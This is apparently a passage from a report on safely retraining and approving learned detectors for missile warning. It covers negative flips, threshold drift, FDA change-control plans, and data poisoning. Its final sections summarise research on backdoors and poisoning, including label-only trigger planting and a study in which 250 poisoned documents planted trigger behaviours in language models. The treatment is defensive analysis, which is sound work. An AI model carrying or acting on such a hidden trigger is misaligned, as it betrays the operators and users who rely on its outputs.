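new score = 1.4 × brightness + 1.9 × speed − 3.1
```

The old version reports a bright, slow object (brightness 2, speed 0.5) and ignores a dim, fast one (brightness 0.5, speed 2). The new version does the opposite. A careful reviewer could work this out from the formulas, but even a small image-recognition network has about 12 million parameters, and the effect of each depends on the others. The Air Force's 1997 rule requires programmers to mark every altered line. For a retrained network, they would have to mark nearly all 12 million parameters, and the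 marks would not help a reviewer understand the change.

Retraining can change the detector even if the engineers make no deliberate changes, because training usually starts from random parameter values. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different starting values. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of them.

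The labels matter too. If an analyst decides that a track previously labelled as a missile was a meteor, the next version will learn from the correction. A new release of the training software may round numbers differently or have a different default setting. The baseline for a learned detector therefore needs to include:

- the file of fitted parameters, with a checksum to show that nobody has altered it
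- the exact training data, including a record of what the engineers left out and why
- the labels, the rules for assigning them, and any later corrections
- the network's design, the training program and all its settings
- the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the examples
- the versions of the software libraries and the type of processor
- the steps that prepare sensor data for the detector, including calibration tables
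- the threshold, and any formula that converts raw scores into probabilities
- the test results for every event as well as the averages

To restore an old version, engineers need the parameter file and the software that runs it. They need the rest to investigate why the versions differ. Repeating the training from the same records may not reproduce the parameters exactly, because processors that add many numbers in parallel can round them differently from one run to the next. The protected library therefore has to hold the parameter file itself.

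### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose that testers run both versions of a detector on 1,000 events. The old version errs on 10 and the new one on 6, but the old version had handled 5 of those 6 correctly:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 985 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 9 | 1 |

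The new version has corrected nine errors and introduced five. Whether it is better depends on which errors these are. If the nine were brief false tracks and one of the five is a missed submarine launch, most commanders would prefer the old version. Crews may also have learned to recognise the old version's mistakes, but the five new ones would be unfamiliar.

The apparent improvement may also be luck. The versions differ on 14 events, of which the new one was right on nine and the old one on five. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42 per cent of the time.

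Yan and colleagues wanted to reduce negative flips without losing the benefit of an update. In ordinary training, a program adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The team added a second term:

```
total loss = ordinary loss
           + sum over examples of (α + β × c) × D
```

D is the distance between the new model's output and the old model's, and c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. The most effective setting, α = 1 and β = 5, gives imitating the old model six times as much weight on examples it got right as on those it got wrong. The team called this method focal distillation and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

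| Change from old model to new | Error rate, old → new, without the method | Negative flips without it | Negative flips with its better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design and data, trained again | 30.24% → 30.29% | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Larger network | 30.24% → 25.85% | 4.89% | 2.90% |
| Twice as many examples | 28.58% → 23.65% | 3.98% | 2.85% |
| 1,000 categories instead of 500 | 19.30% → 23.65% | 8.05% | 7.07% |

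The method worked best when only the training run had changed, and it usually raised the new model's error rate slightly. Starting the new model from the old one's parameters did not remove the flips either. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks in each version cut the flips to 1.70 per cent, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

The weak result for new categories is a concern for missile warning, where a new type of missile may be the reason for retraining. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem through the margin, the score of the correct category minus the highest score among the others. Suppose a launch scores 5 for its true type and 3 for the nearest alternative, a margin of 2. If engineers add a similar missile type that scores 4.5, the margin falls to 0.5, and a small shift in the parameters can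 change the answer.

The method gives the new categories a bonus during training, which forces the network to separate the old ones by a wider margin. It removes the bonus afterwards. The bonus alone would make the model worse at recognising the new categories, so the model also learns from a second network trained normally on all the categories. On ImageNet, negative flips among the old categories fell from 9.15 to about 6 per cent. One variant achieved this without increasing the overall error rate.

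These results come from models that got roughly 20 to 30 per cent of photographs wrong. The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so an accurate missile filter would have far fewer negative flips, but those could still include an event that matters.

Recent studies have found the same problem in large language models, which are updated often enough for outsiders to compare many versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' judgements of how relevant a text was to a query with human judgements. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but misjudged 5.7 per cent of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

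The effect of an update also depended on the rest of the system. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, exact agreement on one set of texts fell from 56 to 36 per cent under one set of instructions and rose from 39 to 45 per cent under another. Testing a new model by itself may therefore miss problems that appear once it is connected to the rest of the system.

Software that warned operators about likely flips as they happen would help. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six pairs of models and found none that worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear gain. It was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a test of 164.

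This is easier when a detector chooses only between "launch" and "no launch", because when two versions disagree, one of them must be right. In the example of 1,000 events, officers could run both versions and examine the 14 disagreements. If they judged all 14 correctly, the only remaining error would be the one both versions made. At 6,500 events a month, this would mean about three extra checks a day.

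### New missiles, new sensors and seasons

A locked model's parameters stay fixed until somebody approves a new version, which prevents negative flips until then. But its error rates can still rise because the data it receives keep changing.

One reason to retrain a detector is that foreign missiles change. Stengel told Defense News that when countries modify their weapons or develop new ones, developers have to add those weapons to the training scenarios. He also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. A filter trained on an older satellite's data may not recognise these tracks, because the older satellite never detected them.

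American sensors are changing now. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on 1 October that the Space Force had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepared to field a new warning architecture. Defense Daily reported that FORGE has taken in data from a wide-view satellite, which is another new input. In August, Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced that SciTec had won a $93.7 million contract to digitise ground-based radars. Old sensors also change as their electronics age and their readings drift.

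A detector needs training examples from every season. If engineers retrained it only on data from January to June, it would have no examples of the kind of sunlight that probably caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, near the September equinox. Recent data help a detector adapt to a new sensor, but engineers should keep the older recordings in the training set too.

A filter can also distort its own future training data. If it hides a real launch from the operators, nobody may correct the label, and the next version may learn that such launches are false tracks. To prevent this, analysts could compare the rejected tracks with launches known from radar or intelligence. This would be more useful than regularly examining a random sample of the rejected tracks. On Sodders's figures, real events are so rare that a sample of a few hundred would probably contain none, even if the filter were rejecting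 many of them.

### The same threshold with a different meaning

After retraining, a detector's scores may be on a different scale. Suppose that retraining makes every score 20 per cent lower in the earlier example, where readings averaged 0 for harmless events and 4 for attacks and the threshold was 3. The new version ranks all events in the same order, so it is just as good at telling attacks from harmless events. But the threshold no longer means the same thing:

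| Version | Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 harmless events | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 1.35 | 16% |
| Retrained | 3 | 0.09 | 40% |
| Retrained, threshold adjusted | 2.4 | 1.35 | 16% |

An auditor comparing the settings would find the approved threshold of 3 unchanged, although the detector now misses more than twice as many attacks. The operators would probably notice only the drop in false alarms.

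Changing the mix of training examples can have the opposite effect. Many detectors estimate the probability that an event is real, and this estimate depends on how common real events were in training:

```
estimated odds = likelihood ratio × odds in the training data
```

If the training data contain one launch for every 100 harmless events, an event needs a likelihood ratio of 100 to reach a 50 per cent probability of being a launch. Suppose engineers add simulated launches of a new missile until there is one launch for every 10 harmless events. A ratio of 10 is then enough. With the same two distributions and a threshold of 50 per cent, false alarms rise from 0.8 to 5 per 1,000 harmless events.

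Engineers can correct both problems by recalibrating the scores on events not used in training. They can then set the threshold to give the false alarm and miss rates that officials have approved. A threshold of 3 may be right for one version but dangerous for the next, which strengthens the case for approving rates instead of a particular threshold.

### Testing without examples of an attack

Most evidence about a retrained detector comes from harmless events and a few test launches. Testers can combine several methods, but no method can measure how often the detector would miss part of a real attack.

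Comparing the two versions case by case on a replay library is the most direct way to find negative flips. Testers could require the new version to pass certain cases, such as the October 1979 rocket body. Forbidding all negative flips would block almost every update, including good ones. Yan and colleagues found them on about 3 per cent of images even when they replaced a 2012 network with a far more accurate one. If both versions would miss a new type of attack, the comparison would show no difference between them.

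Testers might separate the results by missile type, satellite, region, viewing angle and month, because the average can hide losses in some groups. In the ImageNet experiment by Ricci and colleagues, ordinary training on new categories raised the error rate on the old ones from 25.6 to 28.4 per cent.

Subgroups of real launches would be very small, though. Sodders's figures give about 65 real events a year. If these were spread evenly over 13 types of missile, testers would have five of each, and a detector that detected all five could still miss 45 per cent of launches of that type. Subgroup results are therefore much more useful for finding where false alarms have increased than for showing that no type of missile has become harder to detect.

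A calibration test checks whether the probabilities a detector gives match how often its tracks turn out to be real. For example, about 85 per cent of the tracks given a probability between 80 and 90 per cent should be real. With thousands of harmless tracks a month, testers can quickly find out whether the threshold lets too many of them through. But a detector that is well calibrated in peacetime may not be in a war, when there may be far more launches, from different places and closer together.

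In stress cases, testers go beyond the recordings by adding noise, removing a satellite's data, simulating many launches at once, or dimming a missile's signal step by step until each version loses it. If the old version can follow the missile at 40 per cent of its normal brightness and the new one loses it at 55 per cent, retraining has made the detector less robust, even if both versions handle the original recording correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats such losses of robustness separately from ordinary negative flips, because an update can cause either.

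Simulated attacks are an especially risky way to test a learned detector. If the training data include simulated launches, the network may learn to recognise a quirk of the simulator, such as noise that is too regular. It would then do very well on more launches from the same simulator and badly on real ones. Testers should therefore build some attacks with a simulator the developers have not used, and check the detector on real test launches kept out of the training data.

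Shadow running on live data is the best way to find problems with new sensors, delayed data and the computers, because recordings may not include these problems. ShakeAlert's testers do it for at least two weeks. A month would give testers about 6,500 potential events, enough to measure a substantial change in false tracks, but only about five real events. A year would be much better, because it covers every season and about 65 real events, but even a detector that caught all of them might miss 4.5 per cent of ordinary launches.

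Comparing the software with the crews would also help. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from the US military news service DVIDS, says that one operator consistently beat an automated task involved in reporting missile events, but does not say whether the software for that task was learned. A new version that improves on the old one may still be worse than a good operator. Testers can detect this in a shadow run if they also record the crew's judgements.

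A year of shadow running would be hard to combine with frequent retraining. If engineers retrained the detector every three months, three newer versions would be ready before the first had finished its trial. They could instead put each new version into service after a shorter trial and keep the old one running beside it, with officers checking any cases where the two disagree. The old version could still catch a launch that the new one had stopped recognising.

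## Changes approved in advance for medical AI and how far the scheme carries over

Makers of medical AI also have to reconcile frequent retraining with slow approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers describe future changes, and the tests those changes must pass, in their applications to sell a device. Once the FDA approves this predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker can make the listed changes without applying again. Commanders could in principle approve retraining of a launch detector in the same way. But the medical scheme depends on a steady supply of confirmed cases, and attack warning has very few.

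### From a discussion paper to law

FDA proposed the plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still locked models when FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024. A maker that wanted to change one significantly normally had to apply again. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median wait of 162 days for machine learning devices authorised in 2024. At that speed, a maker that retrained its model every three months would have a new version ready before FDA had decided on the last one.

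Congress wrote the plans into law on 29 December 2022, as section 515C of the device law. Most AI devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For these, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any such change", so a maker cannot sell an inadequate device by promising to improve it later. The Air Force would have struggled to meet this condition with 427M, which went into use before it was finished.

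The law also guards against a gradual decline from one product to the next. Under the U.S. Code, a company seeking to show that its device is equivalent to an older one must compare it with the version FDA originally authorised, not a version changed under a plan.

FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 4 December 2024. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, the final version added that a maker who revises a plan should send FDA a copy with tracked changes, which shows how the plan differs from the previous version.

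FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The reissued version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes its flowchart and example scenarios, which the 2024 text also had.

On 18 August 2026 FDA released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Comments are due by 19 October, and the paper proposes no policy changes, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Such a device can change when another company updates the model it runs on. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists change plans approved in advance as one mechanism FDA is considering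 for such changes. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans to make. FDA wants the list to be short and specific. It also wants to know how often the maker expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether the changes will install automatically. FDA will consider plans for devices that keep learning without human involvement, but it suggests makers set limits on how far such a device may change.

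The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria, which the maker must set in advance. The protocol must also link each planned change to a specific test.

The impact assessment covers benefits and risks. The maker compares the original device with versions that each contain one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Such an assessment might have led someone to ask what would happen if the Patriot's new clock routine ran alongside the old one.

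The guidance is not legally binding, but makers have to follow an approved plan. If a maker departs from its plan, its device could stop meeting the legal requirements for sale, and FDA could seek to have the device seized.

### Retraining a patient monitor

One of FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a warning system. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of dangerous instability. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without losing more than a fixed amount of sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects). FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so the numbers and some of the procedural details below are invented.

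The maker collects new recordings from several hospitals. It reserves some of them, generally from hospitals that supplied no training data, as a test set that the developers cannot see. Three doctors who don't know whether the alarm sounded review each record to establish which patients became unstable. The maker has to justify this procedure, called the reference standard, to FDA.

Under the plan, the maker will retrain the model when there are 10,000 new patient records, or sooner if the incoming data change noticeably. The plan also lists the parts of the model that may change.

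The original version detected 90 per cent of real episodes. The plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points, and the test must establish this with 95 per cent confidence. The test set contains 1,000 real episodes:

```
detected by the old version        900
detected by the new version        895
detected only by the old version    25
detected only by the new version    20

change in sensitivity   = −5 / 1,000 = −0.5 points
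standard error          ≈ √(25 + 20) / 1,000 ≈ 0.67 points
largest plausible loss  ≈ 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.67 ≈ 1.6 points
```

The new version passes this test. It also meets the other criterion, because false alarms on the same recordings fall from 400 to 300, a drop too large to be due to chance. If it had failed either, the maker would have had to record the failure and keep the new version out of use.

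Both criteria concern totals. The new version misses 25 patients whom the old one detected, and the plan accepts these negative flips because 20 corrections partly offset them. A plan for a launch detector would also need a rule for cases that no new version may get wrong.

FDA also expects the maker to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. If each version were compared only with the previous one, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and pass, for a total loss of 7.5 points.

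When the maker releases the new version, it updates the labelling, tells hospitals how the performance has changed, and checks that the alarm still sounds on the updated equipment. Afterwards it tracks harmful incidents by version and looks for groups of patients for whom the software has become less accurate. FDA asks whether the maker will have a plan to restore an earlier version, but only in a list of sample questions and only "if applicable". The scheme therefore puts much less weight on rollback than on the acceptance criteria.

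### Changes that need a new application

Several of FDA's examples pair a change that the plan covers with one that it does not:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms at nearly the same sensitivity | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
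| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes on X-rays | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |
| Ventilator software | Better advice for one group of patients | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer made the change it had planned but could not use the reference standard it had promised. FDA would require a new application because its approval covered the method of testing the change as well as the change.

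The 2024 paper *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* includes slight adaptations of a device's intended use among the acceptable changes, but FDA's final text requires every planned change to stay within the intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

### A real update and the published record

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve that its maker carried out under an approved plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing test result.

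The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. The versions disagreed on 10 patients. The published figures imply that the new version was right on eight of them and the old one on two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance.

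The plan required only evidence that neither measure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points from the first version. That margin is generous, since a 10-point loss of sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom the first version detected. But with only 83 confirmed cases, even a new version as good as the first would probably have failed a test with a 3-point margin.

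IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, took part in the study. The scans came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either version handles newer scanners. IMVARIA kept the first version as a fallback, and the software used it for the 29 patients who had no breathing test result.

Most devices do not have such a plan. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 machine learning devices FDA authorised in 2024 had one (16.7 per cent). They suggest that makers were unsure how to meet FDA's expectations. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

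The public summaries also disclose little. Only 49 of the 168 gave both sensitivity and specificity, so for most of the devices an outsider could not tell from the summary what original performance later versions would have to match.

### Published criticism and the European rule

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators tell makers what they must do but not how to do it. For example, the FDA does not say which measurements should trigger a rollback or how large a loss of performance is acceptable. The researchers built software that applies rules on these points to each retrained model, and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

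Their rules required a new model to have a sensitivity of at least 66 per cent and to fall no more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3 per cent. One retrained model reached 70.2 per cent, which was above the minimum but 2.1 points below the original, so the software referred it for clinical review. In another trial, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The new model's sensitivity fell to 43 per cent, and the released model failed on the same data. A maker in that position has no good version to install, and restoring an even older one may not help.

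They also criticise the monitoring of devices already in use. The FDA's database collects reports of individual harmful events, so a gradual loss of accuracy may never appear in it.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more favourable and calls the FDA's regime a strong institutional design, partly on the grounds that most current devices use fixed algorithms whose decision logic people can examine. This is too optimistic for neural networks, whose parameters are no easier to read when they are fixed.

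Another concern is that developers use AI models as judges to choose between updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way, though it acknowledges that its proposals need testing. By the same principle, a launch detector chosen for its results on one simulator should have to pass a test that doesn't use that simulator.

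Under a related rule in Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a change that the maker determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation does not require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law's requirements. Afdideh and colleagues write that it is still unclear which other changes are substantial enough to require one, and that no EU instrument yet provides a full equivalent of the FDA's plan.

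All these arguments are about medicine. The comparison with attack warning below is an inference from FDA's rules and the history of warning systems, not a position of FDA or these researchers.

### Real cases and confirmed outcomes

Suppose a medical device processes 5,000 confirmed cases of a disease each year. Its maker trains a new version that is exactly as sensitive as the old one, although the two give different results on 4.5 per cent of real cases, as in the patient monitor example. The new version needs about 310 real cases to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the 3-point test, and the device processes that many in just over three weeks.

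A missile warning filter would need nearly five years, assuming the 65 or so real events a year that Sodders's figures imply. Those events would be ordinary launches. No mass nuclear attack has ever occurred, so testers can only use simulations to check a criterion for detecting one. Fibresolve's plan, which concerned a rare disease, allowed a wide margin because it had only 83 positive cases, but a wide margin can't compensate for having no cases.

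Doctors can also find out whether a diagnosis was right. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of patients. Such checks matter because software often does worse outside its developers' own data. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, Fibresolve's first version had a sensitivity of 67 per cent on the developers' validation data, but only 55 per cent on the best scans in the later study and 41 per cent on all of them. Researchers could measure this drop because they had confirmed cases to compare against. The performance of a detector trained on simulated attacks could drop just as much in a real one, and nobody would know beforehand.

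A false report of a missile attack is easy to confirm, because everyone knows within about half an hour that no missiles arrived. False alarms in an intensive care unit can be harder to confirm, because staff may treat a patient before anyone can tell whether the alarm was justified. Missile warning crews also see thousands of harmless events a month. The limits on false alarms in an FDA-style plan could therefore carry over almost unchanged, but the limits on missed detections would depend on test launches and simulations.

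### Regulators and monitoring

The FDA neither makes nor uses the devices it regulates. Strategic Command, which certifies changes to the American warning system, is independent of the contractors but relies on the system, so it may be tempted to accept a doubtful update that promises faster or more sensitive warning. NORAD shares in the approval, which provides some protection, but it uses the system too.

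An independent regulator is especially important because, after approval, the maker tests each new version and decides whether it has passed, without waiting for FDA to check the results. FDA relies on the maker's records and the threat of enforcement. If the commands copied only the advance approval, they would in effect let a contractor approve its own updates. An outside tester could reduce this risk by holding the test set and running the final test.

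If a plan is inadequate, the maker can also withdraw it and FDA can still authorise the device. The commands could do the same for FORGE by accepting a learned component as a locked model and requiring separate approval each time SciTec retrains it.

Some monitoring methods would work well in attack warning because they do not require confirmed outcomes. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether software could detect when patient data came from a different hospital. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms on data from the original one. A filter that receives 6,500 potential missile events a month would collect 500 in a little over two days. The method detects only changes in the inputs, so it could miss a case in which the same signals had come to mean something different.

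Letting such a monitor switch the detector off would also be dangerous. A mass attack would change the incoming data enormously, so a rule that replaced the detector after any sharp change in its inputs could remove it during the attack. The monitor should instead alert an officer, and the crew should keep receiving the detector's output while the officer investigates.

### The cost of one error, secrecy and adversaries

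A bad medical update can harm many patients, but usually one at a time, and the maker may be able to withdraw it after the first few. A regulator can reasonably weigh 25 newly missed patients against a large reduction in false alarms. Weighing totals this way makes much less sense for attack warning, where one false report could contribute to a nuclear war and one missed detection could leave a country unwarned.

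Medicine also provides little experience of using the scheme for its most dangerous devices. All 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues counted were in the middle of FDA's three risk classes. But a detector's report is not an order to launch. People can still catch an error through dual phenomenology and the crew's judgement, just as a doctor can overrule a diagnosis.

FDA recommends that makers publish a summary of the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. Publishing a limit on a launch detector's missed detections could show an attacker what to exploit. Officials with security clearances could still write and review a secret plan for changes, but outside researchers could not count such plans or notice that a margin was too wide. The medical scheme is not fully open either, since IMVARIA keeps Fibresolve's full design and training procedure secret.

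The biggest difference from medicine may be that a country developing a new missile can choose its timing and try to make the missile hard to recognise, while diseases do not change in order to evade a scanner. This is a good argument for approving changes in advance, because if approving an update takes months, the detector may miss the new missile in the meantime.

But a new missile type, the most urgent reason to retrain a launch detector, is also one of the hardest changes to approve in advance. It resembles the feeding tube example, in which FDA would require a new application before the software could look for a collapsed lung on the same X-rays. In the ImageNet experiments, rates of negative flips were also especially high when engineers added new categories.

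An adversary who obtained the plan would also learn when the engineers intended to retrain the detector and what data they would use. This would help anyone trying to poison that data. FDA asks medical device makers how they will prevent malicious additions and deletions of data, but lets them choose the methods.

### What attack warning could adopt

Engineers will have to change learned detectors whether or not they plan ahead, and without a plan they may have to make important decisions in a hurry. In 1980 NORAD had a standby computer but did not switch to it until after the false alert of 6 June. If officials had agreed beforehand to switch after any unexplained report of missiles, NORAD would have switched on 28 May, when the fault first appeared, and would probably have avoided both June alerts. It would, however, have lost some displays for attack assessment. A rollback plan for a learned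 detector should likewise name the trigger, the version to restore and the officer who may order it.

Fixing acceptance criteria in advance helps for a similar reason. When a deadline is close and a new version narrowly fails, people can easily persuade themselves that the limit was too strict. The Air Force accepted displays at Cheyenne Mountain that were far slower than the specification allowed. Commanders could still overrule a criterion set in a written plan, but they would have to do so openly and sign for the decision.

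Advance approval is easiest to justify for changes that cannot alter an alarm. In the FDA's feeding tube example, the software moves suspicious X-rays up the queue, but a radiologist still reads every X-ray. Comparable changes in a warning system might include compressing stored recordings or improving a maintenance report. Testers could run the old and new versions on recordings and simulated raids, and require the warning messages to be identical and to arrive on time. If any message differed, the change would need separate approval.

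This test does not require anyone to know the right answer, so the lack of real attacks matters much less, but the test still cannot cover every possible input. Engineers would also have to show that the changed software could not affect the warnings indirectly, the way one function could affect another on 427M's shared processor. The best way to do this is to run the changed software on a separate computer that cannot send or delay a warning. A filter that hides tracks from operators would not qualify, even if everything else it did were harmless.

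Recalibrating the threshold after retraining is a harder case. Commanders could approve this in advance within written limits if the previous version kept running beside the new one and officers checked the cases where the two disagreed. Running both versions together would go further than Fibresolve's fallback, which runs only when a patient's data are incomplete.

If engineers retrain the detection rule itself for a new missile or sensor, the commanders should approve each version separately. They could still agree on the test data, the limits and the rollback procedure beforehand, so that they would only have to judge the results once the new version was ready.

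## Attacks through training data and software updates

Commanders who approve each retrained version separately have to trust the data, test results and files they are given. An intruder who corrupted any of these could get a harmful version approved even if the approval rules were sound. Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned a missile warning detector's training data, so the risk has to be judged from experiments on other models and attacks on ordinary software.

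### From the sensor to the installed model

Many people handle a recording before it affects the detector in service. An intruder could interfere at any stage, and a different control should reveal the interference at each one.

| Stage | What an intruder could alter | Control that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensor readings or calibration | Comparison with another sensor's record of the same event |
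| Labelling | Whether an event counts as a launch | A second analyst who has not seen the first answer |
| Storage | The set of recordings, or their contents | Checksums and a signed log of every change |
| Outside components | A software library or ready-trained model | Tests in isolation and a register of approved versions |
| Training | The settings or the fitted parameters | An independent team that repeats the training |
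| Evaluation | The test cases or the reported results | An outside tester with a separate set of cases |
| Signing | Which file receives the signature | Comparison of the signed file with the tested one |
| Delivery | The file on its way to the site | A signature check before installation |

The controls near the end of the process are the easiest to automate, but they reveal little about damage done near the start. If an analyst enters a false label, the signed log will record it without showing that it is false.

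Labels need particular care because of backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when a certain feature, the trigger, is present, and behave normally otherwise. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for everyday objects that already appear beside the main subject in image collections such as ImageNet. They could turn such an object into a trigger by relabelling the pictures that contain it. They wanted to help researchers study backdoors, but their method also means that someone with access only to the labels could plant one without altering any images.

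### False alarms, hidden launches and lost trust

An attacker might want the warning system to raise false alarms, miss one kind of launch, or lose its users' trust.

Researchers already study close equivalents of the first two aims in object detectors, which find and classify the objects in a scene. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluated a test for backdoors on 288 models, of which 72 were clean and the rest had backdoors that made them misclassify objects, overlook them, or report objects that were not there.

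If a backdoor caused frequent false alarms, crews would soon notice, and radar data would usually contradict the alarms. A backdoor that produced one false alarm during a crisis would be more dangerous. A backdoor that hides a real launch is harder to discover in advance, because the detector handles everything else correctly and the crew sees nothing unusual. But the attacker can't easily check that it works, so basing a war plan on it would be risky.

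An attacker who wants to destroy trust in a detector may not need a working backdoor. Convincing evidence that someone had gained access to the training library could lead officers to switch the detector off or doubt a real warning, so this attacker might want the intrusion to be discovered. A poisoning attack that causes widespread errors, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls untargeted, would also damage trust, but the poisoned version would probably fail its acceptance tests. Good records protect against false claims of intrusion as well as real ones, because officials can use them to show which versions the intruder could not have touched.

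### The adversary's own tests and exercises

Most of what a detector can learn about foreign missiles comes from foreign test launches and exercises. The government that launches the missiles decides when and how they fly, so it can influence the training data without hacking into any computers.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that readings average 0 for harmless events and 4 for launches, with a standard deviation of 1. A simple training program puts the threshold halfway between the averages, at 2, and the detector misses 2.3 per cent of launches. Now suppose that half the launches in the training data come from one country, whose test launches average 6. The average for all launches rises to 5 and the threshold to 2.5. If that country's wartime launches average 4, the detector will miss 6.7 per cent of them, nearly three times as many. Checksums would not reveal this, because every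 recording is genuine.

Exercises can mislead a detector even when analysts label them correctly. If the library contains a long series of training launches labelled "harmless", the next version may learn to ignore launches of that kind. Analysts can reduce this risk by recording what happened separately from what it meant. They would then enter the Soviet training launch of March 1980 in the library as four real missile launches, and would not give the detector the note that it was an exercise.

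The closest published scenario comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adversary could put physical markings on vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to record. In the paper's experiments, the attacker also changes the labels, which a country cannot do just by staging a test. But *Mirage* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use laser scans in which every poisoned sample keeps its correct label, making it hard to find by inspection. That attacker still has to get the samples into the training set, whereas warning sensors routinely record foreign missile tests.

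The adversary has limited influence over the detector. Its engineers test missiles to find out whether they work, so they learn less if the tests are unrealistic. They also cannot see what the detector has learned. Developers can limit how much any one country's tests affect the decision rule. They can also add simulated launches to the training data, based on the physics of rocket motors, which the adversary does not choose, though the simulations may be wrong.

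### A fixed number of poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported what they called the largest experiments of their kind on language models. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

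The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The team found the same pattern in a later stage of training, when they taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. These are simple behaviours, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted early would survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

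### Poisoned image and radar classifiers

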